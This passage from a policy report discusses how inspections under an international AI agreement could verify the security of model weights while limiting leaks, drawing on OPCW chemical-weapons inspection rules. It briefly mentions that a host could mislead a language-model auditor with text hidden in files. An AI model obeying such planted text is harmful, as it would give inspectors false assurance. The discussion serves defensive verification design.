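Inspectors learn something from the result even if the equipment works perfectly. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who chooses among *k* possible results can convey at most log₂ *k* bits. If the checking program tests ten controls on each of 300 machines, it produces 3,000 separate results, and the two sides can decide how many to combine.

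| What the collecting computer shows | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every control on every machine | 2³⁰⁰⁰ | 3,000 bits |
| A pass or fail for each machine | 2³⁰⁰ | 300 bits |
| The number of failures for each control | 301¹⁰ | 83 bits |
| The total number of failures | 3,001 | 12 bits |
| One overall verdict | 2 | 1 bit |

*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) counts leakage in the same way for a system that checks whether a person wrote a text. Each decision to accept or reject reveals one bit, and the proof itself reveals nothing more. A test must reveal some information to be useful to inspectors, and the paper calculates a minimum for such systems. If true and false claims are equally common, a test that accepts every true claim and 5.8 per cent of false ones must reveal at least 0.81 bits per decision.

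An overall verdict therefore leaks about as little as a useful test can, but it needs a sensible rule for what counts as a pass. Suppose each control on each machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong by accident. If the program demands perfection, an honest developer's chance of passing is only

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5 per cent.

If the program allows up to ten failures, the same developer will almost always pass. But a dishonest host that knows the rule can leave ten faults in the sample on purpose. The program could therefore allow a few failures on most machines but none on the 40 that store the weights.

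Reporting the number of failures for each control may be a better compromise. If 290 of the 300 machines run old software but everything else is in order, the inspectors can see that the developer has a problem with updates. With a single verdict, they would see only a fail, just as they would for a missing two-person rule, and could not tell how serious the problem was.

Inspectors who see only a pass or a fail can still learn a lot by repeating the test. Suppose one of the 300 machines is faulty, and the inspectors may run the program on any group they choose. They test 150 machines, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and keep halving until one machine is left. This takes at most nine runs, because 2⁹ = 512 is more than 300. An agreement should therefore fix the groups in advance and limit the number of runs.

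The number of bits in a result is also a poor measure of the harm from disclosing it. A pass is of little use to a thief, but a rival that sees a fail learns that the developer's weights may be easier to steal than it thought. A fail for a particular control is worse, because the rival also learns where to begin. The harm also depends on who receives the result.

### Settings that protect nothing

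A pass from the checking program means that the settings it checked have the required values. The invented configuration file required two approvals for normal access to the weights but only one in an emergency. A program that checked only the rule for normal access would report a pass, even though one person could still get the weights.

Other automated checks have the same problem. *PCM* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents attach proofs to the messages they send each other. A proof that software tests have passed shows only that a particular command finished successfully, not that the important tests ran, because settings in the same folder can leave the command with nothing meaningful to test. The system also can't prove that something did not happen. The checking program has the same weakness, so it could not show that the host had made no other copy of the weights.

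Inspectors could try to make the check more flexible by using an AI model as the auditor. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a language model that reads private data inside a trusted execution environment and answers true-or-false questions about it. The outside party receives signed answers but never sees the data. At an AI developer, inspectors could ask whether any document or program gives one person access to the weights, without predicting where such an exception would be.

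The system limits the number of questions to stop questioners from reconstructing the data, so an attacker can extract only about 80 bits in a session. That is still enough to identify eight faulty machines at nine questions each. One version of the system also sends some of the data to the company that provides the language model, which an AI developer would probably not accept if that company were a competitor. The auditor might also make a mistake, or the host might mislead it with text hidden in the files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes AI-based verification as promising but dependent on favourable progress in both the capabilities and the safety of AI.

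Experts from several countries could also borrow the idea of a golden copy from warhead verification. They could build a reference system, with its own filters, approval rules and emergency procedures, and use it to protect a worthless file. They could then spend months trying to steal the file and repairing each weakness they found. Because no developer would own the system, they could examine it without covers or escorts. At the developer's site, the checking program would only have to confirm that the machines matched the reference.

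A pass would then mean that the developer uses a design that skilled attackers had failed to break. That is much better evidence than a list of correct settings, and the inspectors would still see only whether the developer passed. All the governments would know the design, but a good design should protect the weights even from someone who knows it, as long as the keys remain secret.

But a flaw the experts had missed would affect every developer that used the design, and each government would have a reason to keep such a flaw to itself. Developers also change their systems constantly, so most real sites would fail if the program accepted only exact matches. If it allowed exceptions, someone would have to see each part of the system that the developer had changed to judge whether the change was safe.

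## Inspectors, staff and what may be reported

Instruments can hide most of a developer's settings, but some inspectors will still see parts of its defences and remember them after they leave. The developer therefore has good reason to care who the inspectors are, whom they question and who receives their findings.

### Who may enter

The OPCW's Director-General chooses the team for a challenge inspection from inspectors the organisation has designated for this work. Paragraph 2 of Part X, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars nationals of either the challenging or the inspected state from the team.

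A state can also refuse individual inspectors, but only in advance. Under Part II of the Verification Annex, reproduced in *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member has 30 days to reject any name on the OPCW's list and need not give a reason. It can object to an accepted inspector later, but the objection takes effect 30 days after that. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host cannot ask for changes to the team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council.

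An AI agreement could copy these rules almost unchanged, but they might not protect a developer well. If China challenged an American developer, the nationality rule would exclude Chinese inspectors but not a citizen of a third country who secretly worked for Beijing. The United States could reject everyone from countries it distrusted, and China could do the same, but that might leave few inspectors able to review a large computer network.

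Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the IAEA's work in Libya, drawing on his experience as an inspector there and in Iraq and South Africa. Libya had obtained drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device. Member states agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two states that already had nuclear weapons, would read the documents and search for the means to build the device. Those two governments presumably learned little from the drawings.

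The equivalent for AI would be to send inspectors from countries that have leading developers. They would already know how such developers train and run models, but not which gateway the inspected developer uses or who approves access to its weights. Those secrets differ at every site, and the countries with the best-qualified inspectors are also the most likely to be rivals.

### The challenger's observer

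The challenging state may not put its nationals on the team, but Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets it send an observer if the host agrees. The host should accept the observer "as a rule", and the final report must record any refusal.

The host decides how much of the site the observer sees, but it must provide a means for the observer to contact the challenger's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. The observer's papers have the same diplomatic protection as the inspectors', but Tucker notes that the observer doesn't have the inspectors' duty to protect sensitive information.

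In one British practice inspection, the person playing the observer received an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused the host of hiding essential information. The experts at Tucker's workshop concluded that a host should show the observer enough to confirm that the inspectors were thorough.

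At an AI developer, the observer could make most of the other protections useless. Even if the host kept the observer out of the machine room, the inspectors would still have to tell the observer if they found a way to reach the weights with one approval. An AI agreement could instead let the observer hear which tests the team had run, but not the results. The challenger could still pass on its suspicions before the visit, but it would be less able to suggest further tests in response to a finding.

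### One inspector at a time

Paragraph 48(g) gives an exceptional right to admit only individual inspectors, which would suit a pilot plant with a new manufacturing process. In Tucker's example, one inspector walks through to check that there are no prohibited weapons or activities inside, while the rest of the team waits at the door.

This limits how many people learn the secret. Suppose each inspector had a 2 per cent chance of secretly working for an intelligence service. The chance that a group of four included at least one spy would be

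1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8 per cent,

compared with 2 per cent for a single inspector. But a single inspector's colleagues must rely on that person's memory, skill and honesty. Part II allows inspectors who disagree to attach their own observations to the report, which is no help if only one of them was in the room.

The paragraph also doesn't specify who chooses the inspector. A host might pick the least experienced member of the team, while a team leader who was a spy could pick himself. For a session at an AI developer's terminal, the team could name several qualified people and draw one at random.

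### How findings leave the site

The inspectors must give the host their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing. They also list the samples, documents and data they will take away, and the host can have copies of the data. But the Convention protects the inspectors' papers as it protects a diplomat's, so the host can't search their notes. The hosts in the Norwegian exercise did search the inspectors' notes, and an AI developer would probably insist on doing the same.

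After returning to base, the team has 72 hours to send a preliminary report to the Director-General, who promptly passes it to the challenger, the host and the Executive Council. Within 20 days of the inspection, the host receives a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW should agree wherever possible. The final report then goes to every member. It describes the findings in general terms and assesses how far the host cooperated, while the details of the suspected violation stay with the OPCW in a protected appendix.

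The right to review the draft would give an AI developer little protection. The challenger and the 41 members of the Council could have read the preliminary report two weeks earlier, and the developer could object only to information unrelated to the inspection, which would not include a weakness in its defences.

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may request only the minimum information it needs, and its staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it. Where possible, the organisation must store information in a form that does not directly identify the site. The annex also repeats Part X's ban on recording unrelated information. Governments that receive confidential information must protect it according to its classification.

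Sensitive papers that inspectors need only for one site may stay locked up there. This would suit an AI developer's list of every route to the model weights. The host could keep the list in a safe under the inspectors' seal, and the inspectorate could keep a hash of it to detect any changes. The next inspection team could then use the list without it having left the country.

If the OPCW suspects a leak, the Director-General must investigate and can discipline the staff responsible or, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. But the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. If AI inspections followed the same rule, a developer whose weights were stolen because an inspector disclosed confidential information could not claim damages from the inspectorate.

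### Evidence about leaks

The Confidentiality Commission settles confidentiality disputes that involve both a member state and the OPCW. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, described how its members would practise conciliation and arbitration on a fictional case, for the first time with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. She presented the commission as prepared for disputes but gave no figures on actual breaches.

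The experts at Tucker's workshop thought information given to the Executive Council was likely to leak, because council members generally pass what they hear to their governments. In their fictional case, the OPCW announces an inspection without naming the country, but someone leaks the name and television crews soon arrive at the gate.

The OPCW has also accused its own inspectors of breaching confidentiality. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, which strongly takes the inspectors' side, is about two members of the team that investigated an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. They objected to how the OPCW had handled the findings, and it penalised them for alleged breaches. According to the article, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization later awarded one of them damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision. Secrecy rules can therefore become part of a dispute over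 whether a report is honest. An AI inspectorate would need to give its staff a protected way to object. Otherwise, an inspector who thought the inspectorate was covering up a failed check might go to the press.

Kelley, a former IAEA insider, draws six lessons from the agency's weapons inspections in the three countries. One is that its security culture needs to improve to the standard that classified work requires. Another is that credibility depends on the inspectors' integrity. Those inspections ended in 2004, so his criticism may not describe the agency's current practice.

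None of this evidence shows how often information leaks. A cautious developer would assume that anything an inspectorate sends to dozens of governments will eventually reach someone who wants the developer's model weights.

### Questioning the staff

Under Part II, chemical inspectors may interview anyone who works at the site, but representatives of the host must be present. The host can object to a question it considers irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors put the question in writing, and their report can record any refusal to answer.

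Tucker describes how inspectors might use an organisation chart to choose whom to interview. The OPCW would rather not show the host its questions in advance, and would follow up prepared questions with unplanned ones. People may talk more freely in an informal conversation. Language can also be a problem. In a practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors knew Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard.

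Staff at an AI developer may know about problems that no settings file records, such as colleagues sharing a password or night staff approving every request without reading it. But an engineer is unlikely to mention these in front of an employer and a government official. The engineer might be more honest if the developer's representatives left the room, but then nobody could stop the inspectors from asking about unreleased models.

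An anonymous survey could avoid some of this difficulty. Suppose that each of the example developer's 400 accounts belongs to one person, and the inspectors ask all 400 whether they have seen anyone bypass the two-person rule in the past year. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. A yes therefore incriminates nobody. If 40 people had seen the rule bypassed, the expected number of yes answers would be

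(400 ÷ 2) + (40 ÷ 2) = 220.

If nobody had seen a bypass, the expected number of yes answers would be 200. The inspectors can estimate how many people saw one by subtracting 200 from the number of yes answers and doubling the result. Because of the coin tosses, the estimate could easily be wrong by 20 people in either direction, so the survey might reveal a common habit but would miss a single incident. If a host told everyone to answer no, the inspectors would notice far fewer than 200 yes answers. The host could avoid this by telling staff to say yes only when they got heads.

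### Hiding who has access

A foreign intelligence service that had the list of people with access to the weights could bribe engineers or threaten their relatives. It could also send an engineer a message that appeared to come from a colleague and contained a password-stealing program. The ten people who can approve requests would be especially valuable targets.

An organisation chart or an ordinary interview would reveal some of these names. The host can hide them in at least four ways, but each leaves the inspectors with less assurance.

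| Protection | What inspectors can still learn | Assurance they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Codes based on roles, such as "approver 3" | Whether the log follows the approval rules | That two codes belong to two people |
| Interviews behind a screen | How staff work in practice | That the speaker really does the job |
| A host official who vouches for the vetting | Who accepts responsibility for the claim | Any independent check |
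| A sample of vetting files without names | What the background checks covered | That each file belongs to a real account holder |

Codes make the two-person rule harder to check, because approver 3 and approver 7 could be the same engineer, who could then approve a request twice. To test for this, the inspectors could ask all ten approvers to stand behind a frosted screen at the same time. Each would use a personal key to approve a test request containing a new random number. If the inspectors count ten silhouettes and receive ten valid approvals, they know that ten people were present with ten keys. The host could still have lent some of the keys to stand-ins.

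A similar test could link an interviewee to an account. Unplanned technical questions would also make it harder for the host to use an actor or a carefully prepared lawyer. But inspectors who used to work in the industry might recognise a former colleague's voice, so the host may want to disguise voices or have staff type their answers. Either measure would make it harder for inspectors to notice hesitation or fear.

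An official's word protects the staff best but gives other governments the least assurance, because the official works for the government they doubt. They can still hold the official responsible if the claim later proves false. An official's word may be all they can get for checks that rely on police or intelligence records that are kept secret.

Vetting files are better evidence, but removing the names may not hide the people. Suppose each file shows which of the 12 buildings someone works in, which of ten jobs the person does and which of eight years the person joined. There are 12 × 10 × 8 = 960 possible combinations. If the 400 people were spread evenly among them, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be

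(959 ÷ 960)³⁹⁹ = 66 per cent.

About two-thirds of the staff would therefore be unique, and a foreign service could identify many of them by comparing the files with public career profiles. The host could remove the building, job and year from the files, but the inspectors might then see little more than a date and a stamp.

The host could also invent convincing files. If it gave the inspectors hashes of all 400 files before the draw, it couldn't write new ones afterwards, but it might have invented some of the originals months earlier. To detect this, someone would have to contact a former employer or a court, which requires the person's name. The two sides could let one inspector from a country they both trust read a few complete files on site and make those enquiries. Because that inspector would learn the names, this method is best kept for a few accounts, including the ten approvers.

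### What happens after a failed check

Suppose an AI agreement copied the Convention's reporting rules. With 24 hours of an inspection left, the inspectors discover that one person at the example developer can get the weights through the emergency procedure. If the team needs a day to travel home and everyone takes all the time the rules allow, the news spreads as follows.

| Time after discovery | Who learns of the fault | Detail |
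|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The inspectors and their escorts | The full result of the test |
| Within hours | The observer, and possibly the challenger's embassy | What the inspectors tell the observer |
| 2 days | The host, in writing | The preliminary findings |
| 6 days | The Director-General, then the challenger, the host and the Council | The preliminary report |
| 21 days | The host | The draft final report |
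| 31 days | All members | A general account, without the protected appendix |

The challenger would be one of the first to learn of a fault, although it may be the state the developer fears most. The developer might be able to repair the fault before the challenger heard, depending on what was wrong. For example, it might change the emergency rule within an hour, perhaps before the observer had made a call. If the fault were in software on all 20,000 machines, the repair would take five days at the earlier rate of 167 machines an hour. The developer would finish a day before the Council received the preliminary report, but several days after the challenger had heard. If the inspectors found that 100 people had never had proper background checks, the developer could suspend their accounts at once, but new checks might take months.

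Immediate full reporting would give governments the most assurance, because they could judge how serious the fault was and watch the repair. It would also put the developer at the greatest risk. Suppose each of the 41 Council members had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the report before the developer finished the repair. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99⁴¹ = 34 per cent.

If the report went to all 193 members, the chance would be 86 per cent. These figures don't include the chance that a member quietly uses the report for its own purposes.

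Computer security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, which gives the company time to repair it. An inspectorate could similarly tell the host about a flaw immediately, test the repair and then report both to other governments. The report would need a fixed deadline, such as 30 days after the inspection, or a host could delay it indefinitely by never finishing the repair. If the flaw remained at the deadline, the inspectorate could report how serious it was but not where it was.

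The inspectorate should wait the same number of days to report clean results as it does to report faults. If it reported clean results after six days and faults after 30, everyone would know on the seventh day that a developer without a report had failed. The inspectorate should also collect the latest hash of the tamper-evident log as soon as it finds a fault, so that the host can't remove evidence that someone has already used the emergency route.

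If the inspectors found an undeclared copy of the weights or signs of a theft, it would be wrong to delay the report. Repairing the developer's network would not protect other countries from a copy already outside it, and their governments would need to know quickly.

Reporting only a pass or fail would reveal the least to a thief, but governments could not tell whether a fail meant one missing background check or an unguarded exit. If the inspectorate waited until the flaw was fixed before reporting a pass, it would also conceal that anyone with the emergency code could have taken the model weights during the previous year.

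A delayed report with a fixed date seems the best of the three options for ordinary faults. Its main drawback is that other governments would rely for up to 30 days on a developer that the inspectorate knew was insecure. It would fail if the observer could phone the embassy with the findings during the delay.

### Inspectors who change jobs

An AI inspectorate would struggle to keep its staff, partly because of the difference in pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point to the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which already makes the organisation lose expertise. With the same limit, an AI inspectorate of 100 inspectors would lose at least 14 in an average year. Many would probably look for work at the companies they had inspected or at their competitors.

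OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the confidentiality annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after their employment ends. Five years is long enough to protect a network address, which may change within months, but may be too short to protect the name of an engineer who stays in the same job for a decade. A breach might also be hard to prove, because a former inspector could help a new employer without copying a document or naming the company where the idea came from.

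Some of what a former inspector could pass on would be harmless. If a former inspector taught a competitor to build a better approval system, the competitor's weights would be safer and nobody else's would be in more danger. The serious risk is that a former inspector tells an intelligence service about unrepaired faults and the people who can approve access. Repairing faults quickly and hiding names from inspectors would reduce the damage.

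Higher pay would help the inspectorate keep people longer if it also dropped the seven-year limit. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each, the bottom of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for senior AI engineers, would cost $50 million a year. Paying them $130,000 each, the top of the present range for OPCW and IAEA inspectors, would cost $13 million. The inspectorate could also pay inspectors who leave not to join a developer for two years. If 14 left each year, it would be paying 28 former inspectors at any time, which would add $14 million a year at $500,000 each. It could save money by hiring network security specialists and auditors for most of the work, since few of the checks require someone who can train a leading AI model.

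It could also limit what each inspector learns, for example by having one check only approvals and another only outgoing data. An inspector who left could then reveal less about any developer. But the inspectors might miss a weakness that involved both, such as one that let an engineer approve an emergency request alone and send the weights over a connection with no limit on outgoing data.
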